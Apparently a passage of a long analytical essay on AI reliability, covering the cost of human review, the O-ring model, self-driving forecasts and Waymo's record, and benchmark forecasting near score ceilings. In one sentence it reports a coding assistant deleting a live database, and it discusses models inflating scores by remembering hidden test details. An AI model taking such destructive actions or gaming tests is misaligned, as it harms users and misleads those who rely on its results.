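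Reviewers may also get worse as errors become rarer. Experiments on visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. If a mistake costs $5,000 and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the highest error rate at which reviewed automation beats a person falls from 1.4% to 0.6%. An employer would have trouble noticing the decline, because at an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 tasks contain only about one error. The only practical way to measure the catch rate is to plant known mistakes among the tasks.

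A quick check misses some mistakes. In *InfraBench*, agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether a repaired system worked but only 38.9% of those on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. A reviewer who only confirmed that the service was running again would have approved many unfinished repairs. Only two of the jobs tested cleanup, though, so the gap may be smaller in other work.

The people who can catch such problems are expensive. Beckett (2026) discusses the engineers who keep large computer systems running, and calls the only credible judges of an agent's decisions "the most expensive humans in the building". Even they don't fully understand the system, and the results of a decision can take hours to appear. Beckett was writing about how to collect ratings for training, but an employer who wanted those engineers to approve an agent's work would also have to pay for their time.

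There are few good measurements of the time people spend checking at work, but a study of robots in a motor factory provides a useful one. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), robots completed 324 insertion and soldering operations in just over five hours. They failed twice, and each repair took a person about 47 seconds. The repairs added only 0.5% to production time, so judged by repair time alone, 99.4% reliability was almost as good as perfect reliability.

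But before the robots arrived, a worker spent about 84 seconds on quality control for each motor. At the new pace of roughly one motor every 170 seconds, the five-hour run would have produced about 110 motors. Inspecting them all the same way would have taken about two and a half hours, compared with a minute and a half for repairs. The factory already paid for inspection when people did the soldering, so this was not an extra cost of automation, but it would be for an office that has never inspected its employees' work line by line.

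### One weak step

Most jobs consist of several tasks, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) builds a model of production on this idea. The theory is named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version of the model, the expected value of the product is its full value multiplied by the success rate of every task. The same multiplication makes errors compound over long tasks.

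Suppose a job succeeds only if ten independent tasks all succeed, and nine of them are 99% reliable while the tenth is 80% reliable. The job succeeds 73% of the time. Improving one of the strong tasks to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, and making all nine perfect raises the job's success rate only to 80%. Improving the weak task to 99% raises it to 90%. Until someone fixes the weak task, most of the money spent on making the others more reliable is wasted.

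Fixing the weak task also becomes more valuable as the others improve, because the gain is multiplied by their success rates. Kremer uses this to explain why workers who make few mistakes tend to work together. The same reasoning suggests that employers will pay more for the last human steps in a job as models take over the rest, if those steps are still necessary.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker succeeds at each of four tasks 90% of the time, so the job succeeds 66% of the time, and that halving the number of tasks would halve the worker's error rate on each. If a machine that also succeeds at each task 90% of the time takes over two of them, the worker's success rate on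 the other two rises to 95% and the job succeeds 73% of the time. If the machine takes over all four, the job's success rate falls back to 66%.

Gans and Goldfarb draw three conclusions. Automating one task changes the return to automating others, so studying tasks one at a time gives an incomplete picture. Firms may need to automate several tasks together, so adoption can jump even if the machines improve smoothly. Workers' income can rise under partial automation, because automating some tasks makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. They also argue that the usual indices of how exposed a job is to automation, which add up the risk task by task, overstate how many workers automation will displace when tasks depend on one another.

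*Workflows and Automation* reaches a related result for a different reason. Doing one task can make a person better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do, and automating the first few tasks in a group may barely raise output. Automating the rest has a larger effect. The same mechanism could weaken human review, since a reviewer who no longer does the work may gradually lose the knowledge needed to check it.

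The O-ring model can underestimate the reliability of machines. The encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that it assumes several less skilled workers can't replace one skilled worker. MAKER broke that assumption by replacing one excellent answer with several cheap ones. This worked because the language model's errors were mostly random. A person or program that catches mistakes between steps also stops them from multiplying. The O-ring model applies best to a step where the language model repeats the same errors and there is no cheap check, so the owner has to pay a person or wait for a better model.

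## Self-driving cars as a forecasting precedent

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of people waiting for a machine to become reliable enough to work unsupervised. Executives promised them by specific dates and forecasting websites recorded odds, so anyone can compare what people expected with what happened. Most of the promised dates were years too early. But as of late 2026, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, carries passengers without a driver in 15 American cities. One company has therefore largely solved the last-mile problem, though only within limited areas.

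### What the companies promised

| Date | Forecast | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Some Phoenix residents could ride, with an employee behind the wheel |
| August 2016 | Ford: a car without a steering wheel in taxi service by 2021 | None in service |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | People drove nearly all of them, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit that year |
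| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip |
| November 2017 | General Motors: large driverless taxi services in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars by 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Fewer than a thousand cars |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None |

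Brin's forecast came closest. Kapoor and MacDuffie (2017), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, note that Google announced its first public testing program, in Phoenix, in April 2017. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there in October 2020, eight years after Brin forecast that it would take five. Forecasts about scale missed by much more. Waymo now gives about 71,000 rides a day, or 7% of the million a day it had envisioned for 2022.

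In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives made around 2017. Eighteen had come due, and none had come true. These forecasts all concerned the same technology in the same few years, so they are closer to one shared mistake than to 18 separate ones. They are therefore weaker evidence than 18 independent failures, which would imply that such forecasts come true less than about 15% of the time.

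Brooks also published his own forecasts in January 2018, which many readers thought gloomy. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. By the start of 2025 he accepted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early, although he does not give it full credit because people help the cars remotely. He also predicted that such services would not reach 50 of the 100 largest cities before 2028. When he reviewed that forecast in January 2026, Waymo was in five cities and had promised five more. It has since reached 15, and the forecast will hold unless Waymo more than triples that number in 2027.

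### What forecasters without a product expected

Members of the public who gave probabilities for future events on forecasting platforms were more cautious than the executives. In December 2015, zavaindar (2015) asked users of the website Metaculus, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* They gave it a 35% chance, and the answer was no. This is a fair test because the question closed 22 months before the deadline.

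Metaculus users' final forecasts gave a 1% chance of yes on three later questions, and all three answers were no. The questions were whether driverless cars would be commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024 (Barnett, 2020), whether Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy during 2021 (tdevassal, 2021, *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability*), and whether an ordinary person would be able to take a self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour (Metaculus, 2022, *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take*). These forecasts are less impressive than they look because users made them when little time remained. For the Oakland question, the site's scoring formula implies that users gave a chance of roughly 12% on average over the year, which is still a good forecast.

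Short-range questions in 2016 went differently. Kapoor and MacDuffie ran a tournament on the platform Good Judgment Open, with four questions about self-driving cars.

| Question in 2016 | Early forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will Google announce public testing in a US city before 2017? | 30% to 50% | No, but it did in April 2017 |
| When will Tesla's driver assistance handle highway exits? | Probably not before 2017 | September 2016 |
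| Will a US state pass a law allowing self-driving cars by the end of the year? | Unlikely | Yes, in September |
| Will a self-driving Uber carrying a member of the public crash by the end of the year? | Unlikely | No |

Forecasters were too pessimistic about two of the four questions, and the Google announcement came less than four months late. Kapoor and MacDuffie concluded that short-run progress had been swift. They were right, but that progress was a poor guide to when cars would drive without supervision. A company can release a feature while a driver is still there to correct it, and a legislature can pass a law before any car is ready, so neither step requires very high reliability. The Uber question could also show little about reliability, because it involved few cars and covered less than three months.

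### Why a perfect ride proved so little

Karpathy rode in one of Google's self-driving cars around Palo Alto in about 2014, before he joined Tesla. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. He now says demonstrations don't impress him, and points out that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986.

Suppose his ride covered 30 miles. By the rule of three, 30 flawless miles rule out only failure rates above about one in ten miles. Human drivers have a crash they would normally report to the police about once every 246,000 miles. The car could therefore still have been 4.4 nines short of human performance.

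Karpathy estimated, without being sure of the number, that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, 4.4 nines would take 7 to 11 years, which from 2014 means between 2021 and 2025. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, which fits the march of nines rather well but is not strong evidence for it, because the calculation applies Tesla's pace to Waymo and treats every failure as a potential crash. If the 2014 car had really failed once in 1,000 miles, the same arithmetic would give 2018 to 2020.

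The remaining failures took so long to fix because they had many different causes. Most driving consists of keeping to a lane and stopping at red lights, which self-driving cars handled early. The remaining failures came from the long tail of rare situations. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said in 2025 that its cars encounter situations every week or month that one driver might encounter once in a lifetime. This is plausible given the mileage. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles, and Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 350 times that by June 2026.

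Brooks describes one such situation outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck stood on a steep, narrow street with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. A Waymo with no passengers came downhill and tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in its way each time because he feared it would hit the truck's driver. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around. Collecting examples of overhanging loads would do little to prepare the car for the next strange scene unless it learned something more general. Drago Anguelov, who led research at Waymo, said in 2021 that handling cases with almost no examples was still an open problem for machine learning, and that Waymo therefore combined it with rules from human experts.

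Waymo's cars can also request help from a person, which is a form of abstention. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, they encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. They were designed to treat these as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. According to the company's explanation, which Brooks quotes, so many requests came at once that replies were slow, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A fallback that works for scattered rare cases can fail when many cars encounter the same rare case at once.

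### Waymo's record in late 2026

By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. If each tenfold reduction counts as one nine, those are improvements of about 0.7 and 1.3 nines over human drivers.

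Independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund, compared crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate 68% below that of human drivers in four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That implies around 64 Waymo crashes, and chance variation in a count of that size means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers also had to judge which crash reports to count, and Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that they discarded roughly a quarter, for instance because they were duplicates. It also reports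 that no other major operator voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

There is less evidence about deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June, just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so data from older miles may not apply to the current system. He also stressed how much people still do behind the scenes. The crash figures therefore measure the cars and their remote helpers together.

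Waymo's freeway service has gone much worse. The company began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025 and paused them nationwide in May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. Its June recall report described more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo updated its software to better handle construction and emergency closures, and in late July it prepared to return to Bay Area freeways, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

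The same kind of failure happened again within months. On November 5 three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the department on "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrective steps. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere.

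Days after California banned robotaxis from freeways, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and that one still had no fix at the end of November. For closed lanes, the remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways.

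The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo gave nearly three million rides in those 40 days, so there was about one incident per 260,000 rides, or 5.4 nines. That figure overstates how reliably the cars handle closures, because most rides never came near a closed freeway lane. The incident rate per closure encountered would be more useful, and it could be much higher. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision, so Waymo's crash statistics don't include them.

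Waymo is closer to the patchy agent described earlier than to the erratic one. Three cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a consistent failure. The company can deal with that by avoiding freeways and continuing to operate on city streets. So the last mile can be mostly finished in one area while regulators call the same cars a hazard in another.

### Whether the comparison holds for language models

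Karpathy is the best-known advocate of comparing language models to self-driving cars. He says that self-driving shaped his intuitions about how long language-model agents will take, because failures in production software can also be very serious. He still considers self-driving unfinished. In October 2025 he said that Waymo had few cars because they were not yet economical, and that the company had partly moved the human driver out of sight by using remote staff.

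Two parts of his argument apply well to language models. The models also face many rare cases, such as unusual combinations of airline rules. Their demonstrations can mislead even more than a test drive, because a company can run a task repeatedly and show only the best attempt, which presents a pass@k result as pass@1.

Brooks argues that people confuse the speed of research with the much slower speed of large-scale deployment. He expects useful language models to need a lot of machinery around them to keep them "boxed in", which resembles Waymo's restriction to mapped areas. But he also says coding assistants made real progress over about a year because developers had specialized them for a narrow use.

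A coding assistant can discard a program that fails its tests, but a car can't undo a collision. Karpathy partly concedes this difference by exempting casual programming from the march of nines. However, the exemption covers only mistakes that someone notices in time. Replit's coding assistant, for example, deleted a live database.

Developers can also start by selling language models for work where errors do little harm, and improve the models while earning money. This difference from self-driving cars is real but smaller than it seems, because carmakers could do something similar with driver assistance. Tesla has sold it since 2015 to people who watch the road and correct the car. A decade later, according to Brooks, Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had about 30 cars, with an employee in the front seat, and at least seven reported accidents by October 2025. Tesla's large supervised business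 did not quickly turn into an unsupervised one. Software developers may do better, since they can move from supervised to unsupervised work one low-risk task at a time.

Patel raised a different objection in his interview with Karpathy. He argued that much of the delay in self-driving came from having to develop basic perception and common sense, and that language models now have a good deal of both. Using one in a new field might then be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that language models are more general, but doubted how much they could do in a new field without further work, since they still have many gaps.

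Waymo served three cities at the start of 2025, five at the end of that year and 15 by November 2026, so what it learned in the first cities evidently helped in the later ones. Yet even after years of city driving and freeway testing, its cars still drove into closed lanes. If language models follow this pattern, they will spread quickly to jobs that resemble those they already do well, but some jobs that look only slightly different will take longer.

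Self-driving cars are a poor guide to how many years language models will need. Part of the delay in driving came from permits, vehicle costs and the time needed to build a fleet. Waymo had agreements for tens of thousands of cars in 2018 and still has fewer than 5,000. A language model that became reliable enough for a job could reach every customer within days, so any delay would come mainly from making it reliable and from how long employers and regulators took to trust it.

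## Forecasting test scores near their ceiling

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts about driverless cars, because the score is known by a set date and permits or factories can't delay it. Several groups have published forecasts of language models' scores since 2021 and graded them afterwards. As a score approaches 100%, the forecast depends heavily on which curve the forecaster extends and on whether any model could score 100%.

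### Choosing a curve

Suppose the best score on a test has risen from 80% to 90% to 95% in successive years. The table projects later scores in four ways, each repeating the latest yearly change.

| Method | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: add 5 points | 100% | 105% |
| Log of the error rate: halve the failures | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| Log-odds: multiply the odds by 2.1 | 97.6% | 98.8% |
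| Log-odds with a maximum of 97% | 96.5% | 96.9% |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, so a score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the odds grow by a constant factor, the score follows an S-curve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%.

The log-odds and error-rate methods give almost the same forecast when scores are near 100%, because halving a small error rate almost exactly doubles the odds of a correct answer. The forecasts differ widely at low scores. From a score of 6.9%, doubling the odds gives 12.9%, while halving the error rate gives 53%.

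Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use S-curves for all 38 tests they study. They cite Owen (2024), who observed that scores roughly follow such a curve over time and as training compute grows, and warned that forecasting is hardest before the steep part begins. They note that the bottom of the curve may need adjusting as well as the top, since guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test.

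### Guessing the true maximum

Suppose a model's true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong and reject every correct answer. The last four columns show how fast failures seem to fall if the forecaster makes no correction, or if they first subtract a guess at the share of faulty questions.

| Year | True accuracy | Observed score | No correction | Subtract 3% | Subtract 5% | Subtract 7% |
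|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 76% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 90% | 85.5% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.3% | 33% | 41% | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 92.6% | 24% | 35% | 50% | 86% |

The model halves its real failures every year, but its progress seems to slow sharply if the measured error rate is left uncorrected, even on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting the correct amount, 5%, from the measured rate recovers the steady halving. A forecaster who subtracts 3% still finds a slowdown, and one who subtracts 7% finds a dramatic acceleration.

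Forecasters could estimate the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, in several ways, but every estimate turned out too low. The 82 faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit would limit scores to 83.6% if no model could pass them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* pooled the results of many models and found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model, although no single model had scored that high. It also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, which implies a maximum of 90% to 95%.

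In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 95.5%. Agentpedia gives these figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). At 95.0%, Fable 5 failed only 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible. Either many of those tasks were hard but solvable, or the model guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. OpenAI had already found signs that GPT-5.2 remembered such details, so contamination is a serious possibility, and it can lift a score above what a model without inside knowledge could reach.

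### The record since 2021

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four tests from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the best scores at the end of June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters expected a rise from 6.9% to 12.7%, but the score reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

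The MATH result depended partly on timing, because Google's Minerva model, which set the record, came out on the day of the deadline. Without it, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast would have been too high. But Samotsvety, a separate group of experienced forecasters, had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026, so a deadline one day earlier would hardly have vindicated the forecasters.

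Progress was also slower than forecast on one of the four tests, which measured whether image classifiers could still correctly label deliberately altered pictures. That test is closer to measuring reliability than MATH or MMLU are.

Forecasts improved after the first round. Steinhardt made his own in July 2022, and according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), the MATH score a year later, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median of 72.5% was too low, since combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%.

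Forecasters made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, gives the best actual score as 74.5%. Across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

How far the forecast for SWE-bench Verified missed depends on which scores are counted. The review starts from 72%, so models gained only 2.5 of the 13 predicted points. In August 2025 tdko put the starting point at about 64% and the latest score at 75%, a gain of 11 of the 21 predicted points. *Checking in on AI-2027* lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in late September. These higher scores seem to come from letting a model make several attempts and choosing among them, so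 a forecaster who mixes the two kinds of score can create a false slowdown or hide a real one.

The most useful record is a survey by the AI Digest, in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's review compared the median forecasts with the results. The table below combines the forecasts for MATH, MMLU and SWE-bench Verified with three of the survey's other tests: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) and Cybench (problems from professional hacking competitions). One row comes from Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), which had only ten forecasters.

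| Test and date | Forecast | Result | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% | 1.6 |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 1.8 |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (AI Digest) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
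| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (Metaculus) | 94.2% | 80.9% | 0.3 |

The last column is a fairer measure than a difference in points. A forecast of 94% can be far too high but at most six points too low, so errors measured in points would skew towards overestimates near 100% even if forecasters had no bias.

The survey's fifth test, RE-Bench, scores machine learning projects on a scale where 1 matches human experts. The median forecast was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. But some participants predicted more than 1.82, the average of the highest scores thought possible on the test's seven tasks, apparently because they hadn't considered that there was a maximum.

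Participants were also fairly realistic about their uncertainty. Their 80% intervals contained the actual result between 70% and 87% of the time, depending on the test. However, the hundred or so intervals for each test were all checked against the same result, so they amount to far fewer than a hundred independent checks.

### Whether forecasters overestimate the end

All three forecasts of 85% or more in the table were too high, and the other five were about right or too low. This is weak evidence that people generally underestimate progress in the middle of a test's range and overestimate it near the top.

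All three overestimates concern SWE-bench Verified, so they are close to a single mistake. Sorting the table by forecast also helps create the pattern, because the highest forecasts tend to include those that were too high by chance. The pattern is less clear when the table is sorted by result. Cybench and SWE-bench Verified both finished 2025 at a little over 80%, but the survey underestimated Cybench and overestimated SWE-bench Verified.

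The overestimates also look smaller when measured in time. OpenAI still gave 80.9% as the best score on SWE-bench Verified in late February 2026. By June 9, Fable 5 had reached 95.0%, a 74% reduction in failures in less than four months. The survey's forecast of 88% was therefore reached two to five months late. The 90% forecast for January 7, 2026 in Metaculus' *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024) was also reached two to five months late.

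At least one forecast for scores near the ceiling was too pessimistic. In December 2025, the Manifold prediction market *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* gave an average date of December 2027, which was about a year and a half too late. Only five people had traded, so this is weak evidence.

A slightly better explanation is that people give too much weight to the latest change. The MATH forecasters had seen little progress, and they guessed too low. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before OpenAI announced the model and about 10% too high afterwards. The model also raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%, and some participants argued that scores on the "steep part of the s-curve" would soon reach 90%. The Manifold traders made their bets after months of slow progress.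 But this explanation was formed in hindsight from a handful of cases, and it doesn't explain Cybench, where some people expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that would draw attention to hacking abilities.

The 2026 round will be a better test, because forecasters made their predictions before the jump on SWE-bench Verified. The new AI Digest survey closed on January 25 and covers progress through the end of the year, so it has no final score yet, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Early signs suggest that predicting too little progress was a bigger mistake than predicting too much. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, forecast software abilities in mid-January, and by early March those forecasts already seemed "much too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

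### Moving to harder tests

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that tests tend to saturate within one to three years. Developers usually then move to harder ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. For each of 60 text-based tests, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. They then converted the result, R, into an index:

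saturation = e^(−R²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. On 29 of the 60 tests it was 0.7 or higher, a range labeled high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how they measure noise. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, they treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so 500 questions count as about 22. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth scores 85%, the index is 0.77, which is in the high saturation category. If all 500 questions are counted, the index is 0.003, which is in the lowest category. Akhtar and colleagues report that using the full number of questions left the ranking of tests largely unchanged, but only 18% of tests stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half of the tests are saturated.

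The index also can't show whether a test is solved. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturated tests from stagnated ones, where similar models are stuck well below the maximum. But the formula uses the best score so far as the maximum, so five models with scores close to 40% would also produce a high index.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a test's age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula used, since more questions reduce the noise. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the tests were private. Tests written by experts seemed to take longer to saturate.

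A harder test gives researchers more failures to study. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. On Pro, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, according to Agentpedia. The gap was 10.8 points, compared with 6.4 on Verified. OpenAI also found less contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word.

SWE-bench Verified still distinguished between these models, however. Opus 4.8 failed 11.4% of the tasks and Fable 5 failed 5.0%, a reduction of 56%, compared with 35% on Pro. Contamination may explain some of the difference, but both tests provided information about the last errors. If every developer had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February, the public record would have ended at 80.9% and looked like a lasting plateau.

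Moving on also leaves the remaining failures unexplained. The 25 tasks Fable 5 failed could all be faulty, or some of the failures could be mistakes that matter to users. Finding out would take another audit. Its passes need checking too. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests, which came from earlier agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. But a forecaster who took the pass rate as the share of problems solved would have overestimated the agents' usefulness.

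### Joining the tests on one scale

Replacing tests breaks the record, because nobody can directly compare 95% on an old test with 80% on a new one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, solves this with models that have taken both tests. It assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with ability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models, and Epoch AI now combines 41 tests.

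Ho and colleagues anchor the scale to WinoGrande, an older language test, by setting its difficulty to 0 and its α to 1. The table shows scores predicted from their ability estimates for WinoGrande and for an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and an α of 3.

| Model | Ability | WinoGrande | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 6% |
| o3 | 2.51 | 92% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 61% |

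o3 and GPT-5 get nearly the same score on the older test but clearly different scores on the harder one. Putting both tests on one scale lets researchers follow progress for longer than any single test could. On that scale, the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models spread.

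The index is less useful for forecasting scores on a single test, because developers specialize. Ho and colleagues mention SWE-bench Verified as one exception, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

Near the top of a test, the formula predicts a failure rate of about e^(−α(C − D)), so a steady rise in ability cuts failures by the same proportion every year. If ability rises by 0.55 a year, each extra nine of reliability would take 4.2 years on a test with an α of 1 and 1.4 years on one with an α of 3. This is a strong assumption about the last errors. Because the index already assumes Karpathy's steady march of nines, a rising index is not evidence for it.

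Faulty questions break that assumption because the basic formula lets scores rise to 100%. If 5% of WinoGrande's answer keys were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and the formula would give it an ability of only 2.94, not far above GPT-5's. The harder tests would correct most of this error, since they affect the estimates for strong models much more.

For the same reason, the index gives almost no information about errors left over from earlier models. If a model improved on hard mathematics but still failed the same 2% of simple questions, its index would rise. Ho and colleagues used each test's average score because many developers don't publish results for individual questions, so the index can't show whether a new model repeats its predecessor's mistakes or makes different ones.

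To track those mistakes, someone would have to keep running the old tests, with corrected answers, on every new model and publish which questions each model got wrong. Vendrow and colleagues' cleaned tests are a starting point, but each is too small to establish even 99% reliability.

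## Reliability thresholds in forecasts of automation

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, to predict when AI could do a job without people. They use it because it has no maximum, whereas test scores stop at 100%. They choose a task length and a required success rate, then extend the trend until a model meets both. Raising the required rate from 50% to 99% can delay the predicted date by two or three years.

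### From a threshold to a date

Suppose the horizon at the required success rate is h today and doubles every d months. It reaches length L after

d × log₂(L / h) months

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on how coding agents affect the software business, applies this method to the 50% and 80% horizons. It extends each trend to horizons of 8 hours (a workday), 40 hours (a week), 167 hours (a month) and 2,000 hours (a year). Its margins of error reflect only the choice of models, not uncertainty about METR's tasks.

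A stricter threshold means starting from a shorter horizon. If the 50% horizon is g times as long as the stricter one, and both double at the same pace, the stricter forecast is later by

d × log₂ g months

This delay is the same for every task length L. The table uses the three curves fitted earlier to GPT-5's results and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the latest estimate for METR's tests.

| Required success rate | Extra months, constant hazard | Extra months, logistic | Extra months, Weibull |
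|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 99% | 22 | 29 | 33 |
| 99.9% | 34 | 44 | 51 |

Beyond 99%, each extra nine takes another 12, 15 or 18 months, depending on the curve. Each nine on a given curve therefore takes the same amount of time, as in Karpathy's march of nines, but only because the forecaster assumed parallel trends. The delays also shrink when progress speeds up, and with METR's original doubling time of seven months, they would all be almost twice as long.

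If the stricter horizon doubles more slowly, every d′ months, the delay becomes

d′ × log₂ g + (d′ − d) × log₂(L / h)

where h is today's 50% horizon. The delay now grows with the length of the task. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours.

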